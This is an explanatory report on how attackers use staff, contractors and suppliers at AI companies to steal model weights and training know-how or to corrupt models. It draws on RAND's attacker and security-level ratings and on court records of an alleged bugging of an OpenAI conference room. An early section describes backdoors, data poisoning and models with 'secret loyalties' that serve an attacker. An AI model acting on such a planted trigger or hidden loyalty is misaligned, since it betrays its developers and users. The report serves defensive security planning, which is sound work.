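# Social engineering of AI company staff and contractors: how people are used to steal or corrupt AI models, and which defences work

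## What attackers want from AI companies, and how people give them access

Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating a person into giving access or information. Criminals and intelligence services have long used it against banks, defence contractors and government offices, and they now use it against companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They can target people other than senior engineers. Researchers, data suppliers, hired raters, outside testers and data-centre technicians all work on a large model before its release, and each has some access that an outsider lacks.

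Security specialists define an insider as anyone with authorised access, including contractors and suppliers' staff, whether or not they mean harm. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) likewise counts contractors with privileged access as insiders, alongside employees. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), insiders have valid credentials and know the systems, so they can skip the elaborate intrusion that an outside attacker needs.

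### Model weights, algorithmic insights and training data

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers to improve the model's answers. The finished numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, called the weights the crown jewels of an AI company, largely because they cost so much to produce. A rival who wants to build a comparable model needs the chips, the data and the research. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the file needs only the hardware to run it and the model's architecture, the layout of its parts, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model below half a cent for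 about 750 words. These figures are for 2023 models and matter here mainly because they show the size of the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a stolen one.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that sells access to its model can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that push companies to deploy their models safely. The size of a leading model's file helps defenders, because copying terabytes of data takes time and produces traffic that a company can notice. Most staff can also do their jobs without being able to read the whole file, so a company can restrict that access.

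The know-how behind a model is much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system, such as a better architecture or a new way of cleaning data. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips can do nearly three times as much after a year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). Some of these insights are brief enough to explain in conversation, and participants in the RAND workshop thought that even one as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

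Stolen weights give a thief one ready-to-use model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The method is only useful, though, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, or can find a buyer who does. A company can also protect one of these assets better than the other. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that most of OpenAI's code sat in a single repository, so anybody who could read the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict access controls.

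Other attackers want to corrupt a model rather than copy it, which in information security is called an attack on its integrity. *AI Integrity* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest subversion is a political slant, which ordinary testing can find fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase that makes it write insecure code. A more extreme form is what IAPS calls secret loyalties, where a model would work for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. IAPS considers backdoors feasible already and thinks models may soon have the abilities that secret loyalties require. It reports that more than 60% of US federal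 employees use AI daily, so a corrupted model could affect intelligence analysis or government software. One way to corrupt a model is data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend.

### The people who handle a model

Work on a model begins with data. Engineers gather text, images and code from the public web, buy more from commercial aggregators and filter the result. The company has limited control over much of this material, and an outsider can poison it without anyone's help. IAPS recounts that in 2025 a lone researcher got a backdoor into the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories.

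Researchers then choose the architecture and the training recipe, and infrastructure engineers run pretraining, the long computation in which the model learns from most of the data. Both groups know many of the company's algorithmic insights. Pretraining also produces the model's weights, and engineers save copies of them during the run. Data centre technicians, who may work for a cloud provider, maintain the machines that store these copies.

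A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, annotators, who usually work for a supplier, write example answers and rate the model's own, and the developer trains the model further on these answers and ratings. The scale can be very large, as the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates. Annotators do not need the weights file, but what they type can become training data. According to *AI Integrity*, an attacker can poison pretraining data without internal access but needs it to poison post-training data.

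Red-teamers attack the model to find its weaknesses before others do. Some are on staff, and others work for outside bodies. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluator METR among the organisations that have tested its models. Red-teamers may need access to an unreleased model, or to a version without its usual safeguards.

After release, operations engineers keep the model running for customers. RAND listed five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public interface through which customers send requests, and installations that another organisation runs for itself. In the last setting, the other organisation's staff become insiders too. Every stage also involves IT staff who issue accounts, and vendors whose software and equipment the company relies on.

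### How attackers use people

Deception works even on loyal employees. The most common form is phishing, in which the attacker sends a deceptive message to many people at once. Spear phishing targets one person or a small group with a message written for them. In elicitation, the attacker starts a friendly technical conversation and steers it towards something the other person should not discuss. This requires no false login page or attachment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers may be more open to such approaches, because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details are secret. Remote workers also can't turn to a colleague at the next desk to ask whether they really sent an email.

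In bribery, an attacker pays for help from someone who knows that giving it is wrong. RAND groups bribes with "cooperation", which covers people who help as a favour, out of ideology or from a grudge against their employer. All of these people are recruited insiders, meaning people already in the job whom an outsider persuades, pays or pressures to help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists financial pressure, foreign recruitment and ideology as the ways an attacker might compromise an employee.

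In extortion, the attacker threatens physical, legal or financial harm to the person or, in extreme cases, their family. Attackers often create their own leverage by talking someone into a small breach that seems harmless, then explaining that it was serious and threatening to report it. Seduction is slower. Intelligence services have used long romantic or sexual relationships to stay close to people who hold secrets, and OpenAI's counterintelligence training covers such "honeypots", according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026).

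An attacker can also use a placed insider, someone who takes a job at the company in order to do harm, sometimes under a false identity. A capable state may train its candidate for years beforehand, which RAND considers costly but highly effective. Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Hiring checks cannot rule that out, because the person may have been honest when they were hired. Former employees are also a risk, because they take what they know with them and may not realise that some of it was secret.

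The US National Insider Threat Task Force, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), defines insider threat as harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly". Witting and unwitting insiders call for different defences. A deceived employee wants to protect the company and will use whatever helps, such as a warning, a rule to confirm odd requests by phone, or a hardware login key that does not work on a fake site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that slightly more advanced social engineering can defeat the most common forms of multifactor authentication, so the type of login check matters.

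None of this stops a willing insider, who has a genuine login and no reason to heed a warning. A company can use screening, monitoring and two-person authorisation, which requires a second person to approve sensitive actions, against that person. Compartmentalisation, which means splitting information and access so that each person has only what their job needs, helps against both trickery and bribery because employees cannot hand over what they cannot reach. Victims of extortion know what they are doing but do it unwillingly, so a company that lets staff report a first mistake without fear for their jobs may remove the attacker's hold over them.

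### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

How much defence a company needs depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each category includes the abilities of those below it. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe systems that can stop attackers in the corresponding category.

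| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million for the outside group | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
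| OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 can likely thwart most of these operations |
| OC5: the most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these operations |

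The wording for SL5 is deliberately weaker. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach that level, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Current best practice at leading AI companies still falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

RAND's OC3 category includes both a disgruntled researcher and a gang of ten professional hackers, who have little in common. The researcher has less money and less skill at breaking in, but already has access. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The measures needed only partly overlap, so RAND's SL3 benchmark combines both sets. A company at SL2 has not planned for insiders at all, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

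The insider in OC3 acts with their own modest resources. An employee recruited or placed by a foreign intelligence service is part of a larger operation, and OC4 and OC5 teams include specialists in human intelligence (recruiting and running human sources). SL3 may therefore be too weak against that employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss planted state operatives only at the fourth level, where they rely on strict compartmentalization to limit the damage and concede that detection remains difficult.

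The scales measure protection against theft, so a high security level does not guarantee that nobody has tampered with the training data. RAND left training-data poisoning out of its 2024 list of attacks because it is unlikely to be part of a theft of weights, and the 2026 study covers integrity only where it affects secrecy. A company could also aim for different levels for different assets, for example the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights.

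### The public record

The evidence on these risks includes analyses of who has access to what, expert ratings, court records, company disclosures, older cases of espionage and hacking, field trials of phishing, laboratory experiments on poisoning, and studies of screening and monitoring. Direct evidence of attacks on AI companies is the scarcest. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But in 2024 RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Mistral and Meta, so the count depends partly on the definition of theft. A short list of known cases is also weak evidence of safety. Victims are reluctant to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise one, as Banerjee observes about sabotage. Courts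 can seal cases, and thefts that go unnoticed are not counted. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Court cases probably over-represent people who copied files carelessly, and RAND warned that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced operations are.

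## What each job can reach, and how experts rate the risk

There are few public cases, so defenders have to base their risk estimates on what each employee could reach and what security specialists think an attacker could achieve. These estimates differ sharply between model weights and algorithmic insights, largely because the weights are much bigger.

### How long a theft takes

A model's weights are made up of learned numbers called parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters fill a 1-terabyte file, which takes just over nine days to send at 10 megabits per second. A researcher can explain a valuable training technique in a minute, in roughly 150 words. Typed out, those words take up about 900 bytes, so the weights file is about a billion times larger.

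The table below repeats the calculation for other sizes and speeds. It assumes that a complete custom training pipeline, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as tens of thousands of lines of code, has 50,000 lines of 40 characters each.

| What leaves the company | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16 bits per parameter | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
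| Weights, 8 bits per parameter | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| Weights, 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 1.1 hours |
| Code for a training pipeline | 2 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | Under a second |
| One-minute explanation, typed | 900 bytes | Under a second | Under a second |

The nine-day estimate depends on connection speed as well as file size. Data-centre links can be far faster than 10 megabits per second, and at 1 gigabit per second a thief could copy the same file in about two hours. A company gets the nine-day delay only if it caps the speed at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and the delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer and stops it. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality, or avoid network limits by carrying the file out on a portable drive.

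A cap like this does not protect insights, because it would delay the theft of training code by less than two seconds and would not slow a conversation at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a hidden microphone or a view of a whiteboard can capture a whole insight, though either would be only a small step in a theft of weights. They cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around. The testers succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. However, the experiment counted any kind of sensitive information, and a glimpse of a training method is useful only to someone who understands it.

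Where information is stored also affects how easy it is to protect. RAND's second security level for weights requires companies to keep them only on servers, never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating insights as completely would be extremely difficult and may be impossible, because insights are also recorded in researchers' notebooks, email attachments, chat logs and draft papers. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

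### Access by job

Neither RAND study breaks its findings down by job or gives headcounts. The entries below are inferences from the usual duties of each job at a company with ordinary internal controls. The last column compares the groups only with one another.

| Job | What it reaches | Can one person act alone? | How visible is misuse? | How many people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and cluster engineers | Weights directly; insights through training code; training data through the storage they run | Often, unless exports need a second person's approval | High for a bulk copy over a monitored network, low for copied code | Few with full access to the weights |
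| Researchers | Insights above all; much of the training data; weights often only through tools that run the model | Yes, for insights | Very low if the insight leaves in conversation | Many |
| Security and IT help-desk staff | Little directly, but they control accounts and tools that can reach all three assets | Yes, if one person can reset a login or change permissions | Medium: logs record the change, but it resembles routine work | Moderate number |
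| Executives and their assistants | Insights in summaries and plans; seldom weights or training data | Yes, for documents; they can also instruct others | Low, because colleagues may hesitate to question them | Few |
| Red-teamers and outside evaluators | The running model, sometimes without safeguards; some insights; seldom the weights file | Yes, within a test account | High for logged queries, low for what testers remember | Few to moderate |
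| Data managers | Training data in bulk; insights about how to select and clean it | Often, unless someone reviews changes | Low if a change looks like ordinary cleaning | Few |
| Annotators | Their own share of the post-training data; instructions that may reveal some insights | Yes, for their own examples | Low for one example, higher if several people label the same item | Very many |
| Suppliers' staff | Anything from one dataset to the machines that hold the weights | Depends on the contract and the supplier's controls | Often low for the AI company, which may not see the supplier's logs | Very many, and hard for the AI company to count |

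Cluster engineers have the most direct access to the weights, and one with administrator rights may be able to start a transfer without anyone else's approval. That makes them obvious targets for bribery and extortion. But there are few of them, so it is practical for a company to vet them carefully and require two people for every export.

Researchers are harder to protect in this way. RAND (2024) observed that far more people need to know a model's architecture than need to read its weights, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run efficiently. Many researchers also travel to conferences with laptops that hold code and documents. When a researcher describes a method to an outsider, the company's computers may have no record of it.

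The number of people who can leak an insight depends on how the company shares information internally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose training team finds a cheaper way to train models. A researcher on the data team asks how the method depends on the data. At a company with no internal barriers, a colleague pastes the full method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Ordinary good security, with encrypted messages and strong login checks, keeps outsiders from seeing the method but still lets every employee open it. If teams share only what others need, the researcher gets a summary, and an attacker who takes over her account gets only the summary.

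The more people who can open the recipe, the more likely an attacker is to get in through one of them. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of succeeding with each employee, and their responses are independent. The chance that at least one lets the attacker in is about 26% if 30 people have access, and above 99.9% if 1,000 do. Real employees' responses are not independent, since a warning from one can protect the rest, but a company still gains a lot by cutting the number of people with access.

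Employees can also reach more than their official permissions suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might reveal restricted methods to an employee who isn't allowed to open the files containing them. An attacker who controls a junior employee's account could then learn more than that employee's job description would suggest.

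Help-desk staff matter for a similar reason. They don't need to read the weights or the research, but a mistaken password reset can give an attacker somebody else's access. The attacker can then move from that account to others. RAND's experts thought a professional criminal group had a better than 80% chance of expanding its access in this way at an average technology company. An attacker could therefore do more damage through a junior employee than that employee's own access suggests.

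Executives usually see insights in slides and briefings, without the code. Their assistants may handle the same documents, along with the executive's calendar and inbox. If the secret is that a certain approach works, a summary can be enough to reveal it, and a rival can then stop spending money on the alternatives. An attacker who controls an executive's account can also send instructions to staff who are used to following that executive's orders.

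A developer can let outside evaluators test a model without giving them its weights. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it gave third parties access to its most capable models through an interface that kept the weights and source code under its control, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In theory a tester could reconstruct the weights from enough answers, and researchers have recovered one component of some OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts gave amateurs, professional hackers and criminal groups each less than a 20% chance of succeeding with this method, and the most capable states 40% to 60%. Misuse of a model without safeguards is a more immediate concern with red-teamers than theft of its weights.

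Data managers and annotators could do more harm by corrupting a model than by stealing one. A manager who sets the rules for filtering data can affect millions of examples at once, whereas an annotator controls only their own work. The best evidence on how much of that work an annotator would have to corrupt comes from laboratory experiments. Expert ratings are little help in judging the risk of corruption. *AI Integrity* argues that protecting models against tampering gets too little attention compared with secrecy, and the RAND studies are consistent with that. The 2026 list includes data poisoning, which the 2024 list did not, but only as a way to make a model leak insights.

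Suppliers' staff are the most varied group. OpenAI said in 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and its technology partner Microsoft, so the people who could reach them already included employees of at least one other company. A wider range of suppliers can reach insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list cloud providers, makers of chat and document tools, vendors of security products that can read code, and consultants with access to technical systems. An AI company can vet its own engineers, but it often has to rely on a contract to make a supplier vet its staff.

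### How RAND collected its ratings

The method for rating these attacks comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security, and another four had previously worked at such companies. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and six worked in the security industry. Only two were specialists in insider threats.

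The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. They kept a method if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was emerging, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

Experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each of five attacker categories, OC1 to OC5. The researchers showed them draft scores, asked for corrections over several rounds, and held workshops to debate the results. Because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, the final scores are the researchers' estimate of the central opinion, not a strict average.

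Each score stands for a range of probabilities. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, a 2 means 20% to 40%, a 3 means 40% to 60%, a 4 means 60% to 80%, and a 5 means more than 80%. The chance applies to one operation against one target, and the experts worked from several assumptions:

- The target is an average technology company with only basic protection, equivalent to SL1.
- The attack succeeds if it directly helps the thief towards the weights, even if many steps remain.
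- The attacker must be willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk.
- The score describes the most capable attacker in each category.

The table gives RAND's 2024 scores for the methods that depend most on people, with the two later additions at the bottom.

| Method | OC1: amateurs | OC2: professional opportunists | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions | OC5: most capable states |
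|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribery or willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Vendors who hold company information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Seduction | No score | No score | No score | No score | No score |
| Former employees | No score; feasible according to the 2026 study | No score | No score | No score | No score |

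### What the scores imply

None of the other 37 methods scores higher than social engineering for any category of attacker. According to the experts, even an amateur with $1,000 has roughly an even chance of tricking someone at an average technology company in a way that helps a theft. The attacker would still be far from having the weights, and a well-defended AI company should resist better than the average company the experts imagined. RAND marked social engineering as a method that could change very rapidly, so its 2024 score may already be out of date.

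The score for bribery and extortion rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3. An amateur has neither the money nor the contacts, and is less likely to take the risk. Part of the reason for the increase may be that OC3 combines criminal groups with people who already work at the company, and the score describes whichever of them is best at the attack. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that every OC3 attacker could bribe an engineer.

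Candidate placement scores 1 until OC4, then reaches 5 for the most capable states. But a score of 1 means that a single attempt has anywhere from a zero to a one in five chance of success. If 50 people apply under false identities and each has an independent 2% chance of getting a job, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. RAND (2024) makes the same general point about repeated attempts, which matters most for methods that an attacker can repeat cheaply.

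RAND also used the scores to decide which defences to recommend. It first placed each protective measure at the lowest security level where the matching attacker scored above 1. Under this rule, protection against social engineering begins at the first level, against bribery and extortion at the third, and against placed candidates at the fourth. RAND then adjusted the results after further discussion with the experts. This was sensible, because the rule alone would treat an attack with a 15% chance of success as infeasible.

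The experts gave fairly similar answers about digital attacks, which RAND defines to include social engineering, but their answers varied widely on human intelligence (bribery, extortion and placement), supply-chain attacks, physical break-ins and eavesdropping. They also differed more about states than about less capable attackers. They therefore probably disagreed more about the score of 5 for a state placing a candidate than about the 5 for a criminal group's social engineering. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so some scores may reflect the views of only a few people.

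The researchers set aside any estimate that contradicted known evidence, such as a claim that a group could not carry out an attack its members had already carried out several times. This prevents obvious mistakes but may raise scores slightly, because a few public cases can disprove an estimate that is too low, but almost no public evidence can disprove one that is too high. RAND expected a larger error in the other direction, with scores too low, because so many state operations stay secret.

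### The 2026 ratings for insights

RAND repeated the exercise for algorithmic insights with a smaller group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The largest groups were security engineering and security leadership, with four people each. Three panel members specialised in human intelligence attacks, and only one was an AI researcher. Participants received worksheets two weeks before the workshop, and the team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

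The resulting list has 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including elicitation, risks from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The report treats seduction as carried over from the 2024 study, although the 2024 ratings have no separate entry for it.

In this study, the researchers asked the experts both what an attacker could do and how well the planned measures would work, and called the difference between the answers a gap score. They used these scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong, and adjusted those levels before publishing the report in July 2026.

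Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as the most important kind of threat. They also judged several kinds of attack feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs. Some of these involve social engineering or former employees, and others involve exposed passwords, badly configured systems or tampered software from outside. According to the report, these attacks work mainly because defenders make mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill.

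However, the report contains no scores for individual methods. It refers readers to an appendix for the full results, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation. It also describes the rating scale in two ways. One chapter describes yes-or-no answers that the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale, and another describes ratings from 1 to 5. Yes-or-no answers would measure how many experts think an attack is feasible, and all of them could answer yes about an attack that would usually fail. A high score based on such answers would not mean the same as a 4 or 5 in the 2024 table, so the two sets of scores can't safely be compared.

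The studies' ratings also seem to differ for less capable attackers. The 2026 summary calls human intelligence threats highly feasible at every level, while in 2024 bribery and extortion scored 1 for amateurs and lone professionals. Some of the difference may come from insights, since an amateur who could never arrange the theft of a terabyte file might still get a researcher talking. Without the individual scores, we cannot tell whether the experts changed their minds about bribery or were thinking mainly of careless talk.

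Participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states. Nearly everyone agreed that insider threats were important, as were screening, monitoring and departure procedures. Because the groups disagreed on other measures, this agreement is more persuasive than a high average rating from one group.

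### Where personnel vetting ranked

A third exercise, published in July 2026 as *AI Security Priorities*, was about what the whole field should work on first. Researchers interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop. More than 20 people took part. They ranked proposed areas of work by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and subject specialists wrote a chapter section on each.

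Personnel vetting for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities is one of the paper's priority areas, but it was not among the top ten for importance or the six most cost-effective. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states ranked first for importance, followed by the sharing of threat information between companies and governments. Several others in the top ten were technical projects, such as hardware that protects weights from tampering. A public collection of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

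This low ranking does not necessarily contradict the RAND workshop, where human intelligence was the leading concern, because the two groups were answering different questions. An expert can think recruited insiders are a grave threat and still rank vetting low, perhaps because companies can begin it without a national programme, or because checks before hiring cannot detect someone who becomes disloyal later. Some of the higher-ranked areas would also help against insiders. Protected hardware, for instance, makes it harder for any engineer to copy weights, vetted or not.

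Some of the paper's authors declare at the start that they have a financial interest in its recommendations. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and hold shares in it. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper states that its recommendations on audits, public-private partnerships, agent permissions, formal verification and risk management for agents could expand the market for one company or the other. Those five subjects make up half of the top ten for importance.

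The outside experts decided the rankings, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, which gave them some influence over how the experts saw the choices. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for features of the method that might favour the companies. Vetting does not appear in the declared interests, so there is no specific reason in them to think that anyone pushed it down the list. But those interests do make a small difference in ranking between vetting and, for example, auditing less informative.

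### Small panels and no outcomes to check

The three exercises are not fully independent. Sella Nevo is an author of all of them. Lahav co-wrote RAND (2024) and the priorities paper, and Brass-Gershovich and Rachel Steratore worked on both 2026 publications. Vijay Bolina, Lisa Einstein and Nicole Nichols, all acknowledged in RAND (2024) for their contributions, later co-wrote the priorities paper. The insights study took its categories of attacker and most of its attack vectors from RAND (2024). Shared authors and methods make the results easier to compare, but all three exercises could have the same blind spot.

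Nobody can yet test the probabilities either. A forecaster who often predicts a 70% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. No comparable record exists for attempts to bribe AI engineers or place spies in AI companies, and a useful one would need to include failed attempts as well as successful ones. The difference between a 3 and a 4 should therefore not decide how a company spends its budget.

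The ratings are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. A company that has prepared for hackers but not for a bribed engineer can see that experts expect criminal groups, as well as states, to be capable of bribery. The company must still estimate how much damage each attack would do, because the scores cover only the chance of success, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately did not estimate the harm from losing a particular insight. Researchers can count the results of some individual steps, such as whether an employee clicks on a deceptive link or an investigator catches someone copying files.

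## Employees of AI companies: court records and company disclosures

Court files and company statements describe only a few employees who allegedly stole from an AI developer or tampered with its models. Most of these accounts come only from prosecutors or the employer, and a jury has ruled on only one case. They still give more detail than an expert rating can about what access each person used and how the company found out.

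### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025 and worked on its product team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* that he is a Saudi national who came to the United States in 2011 to study computer science at MIT and has been a permanent resident since 2020. He had spent five years at Meta and founded a startup. In 2025 he also became a partner at RAED Ventures, a Saudi venture capital firm.

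The case concerns an executive conference room in San Francisco where OpenAI's leaders discussed confidential research, product plans and business deals, and briefed government officials, according to an FBI affidavit quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

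He could still look up a lot from his desk. Prosecutors allege that he used an internal productivity tool to ask about building addresses and meeting rooms, including the rooms' capacities and calendars, according to Newsday's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). They also allege that he searched internal documents with an AI tool meant for staff. According to AsiaOne, he was looking for material on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and on which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers.

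Prosecutors describe one outside approach to Alfozan, which concerned a job. In a filing of 18 October, they wrote that he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family during 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting, the royal told Alfozan about a new Saudi AI programme, tried several times to recruit him and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan answered that he would not leave until his shares vested. Prosecutors did not explain how the two men met, and they did not claim that the royal told Alfozan to record meetings or take information.

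According to the complaint, Alfozan planned the recording for more than a month using ChatGPT and the internal tool. Investigators also accuse him of using his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder and encrypt what it captured, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. They allege that he plugged a small recorder wrapped in toilet paper into the back of the room's television on or about 28 September 2026.

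OpenAI's security team found the device on 30 September during a routine sweep. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it about six times that month. OpenAI says it used its own models to analyse the device and work out who had planted it. The company then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. Prosecutors say he also left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder unattended in another room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

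The sweep found the device within about two days, but the exposure may have lasted much longer. Prosecutors later reported hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a summary of CNBC's coverage. Dozens were allegedly recordings of conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", and many involved what may be trade secrets. If that is right, most of the recording happened before the date OpenAI thinks this device was installed.

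OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about its computer systems, but it doesn't show what a listener could have learned.

#### The charge and the defence

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The offence carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. To convict him, they do not have to prove that the recordings contained trade secrets or that he meant to give them to anybody.

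The complaint does not allege spying, but senior officials suggested a link to it when the Justice Department announced the arrest. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats, and the FBI's director called such work one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Prosecutors have been more cautious about motive. In their October filing, quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they left open whether Alfozan wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They added that the investigation could lead to further serious charges.

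Much of the argument so far has been about whether Alfozan would flee. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His first lawyer, William Pernik, said that the flight was prepaid and that the search and arrest had surprised his client. Pernik also asked the public not to draw conclusions from Alfozan's national origin. Alfozan's wife and baby flew to Qatar the day after the arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. The defence replied that the official was her brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

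On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held in jail. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his entire bond, and Tse objected that this looked like a blank cheque. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His lawyer, by then David Rizk, asked again for his release, arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished.

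Tse agreed to release Alfozan on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must pay half of the $1 million bond, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest. He must also wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

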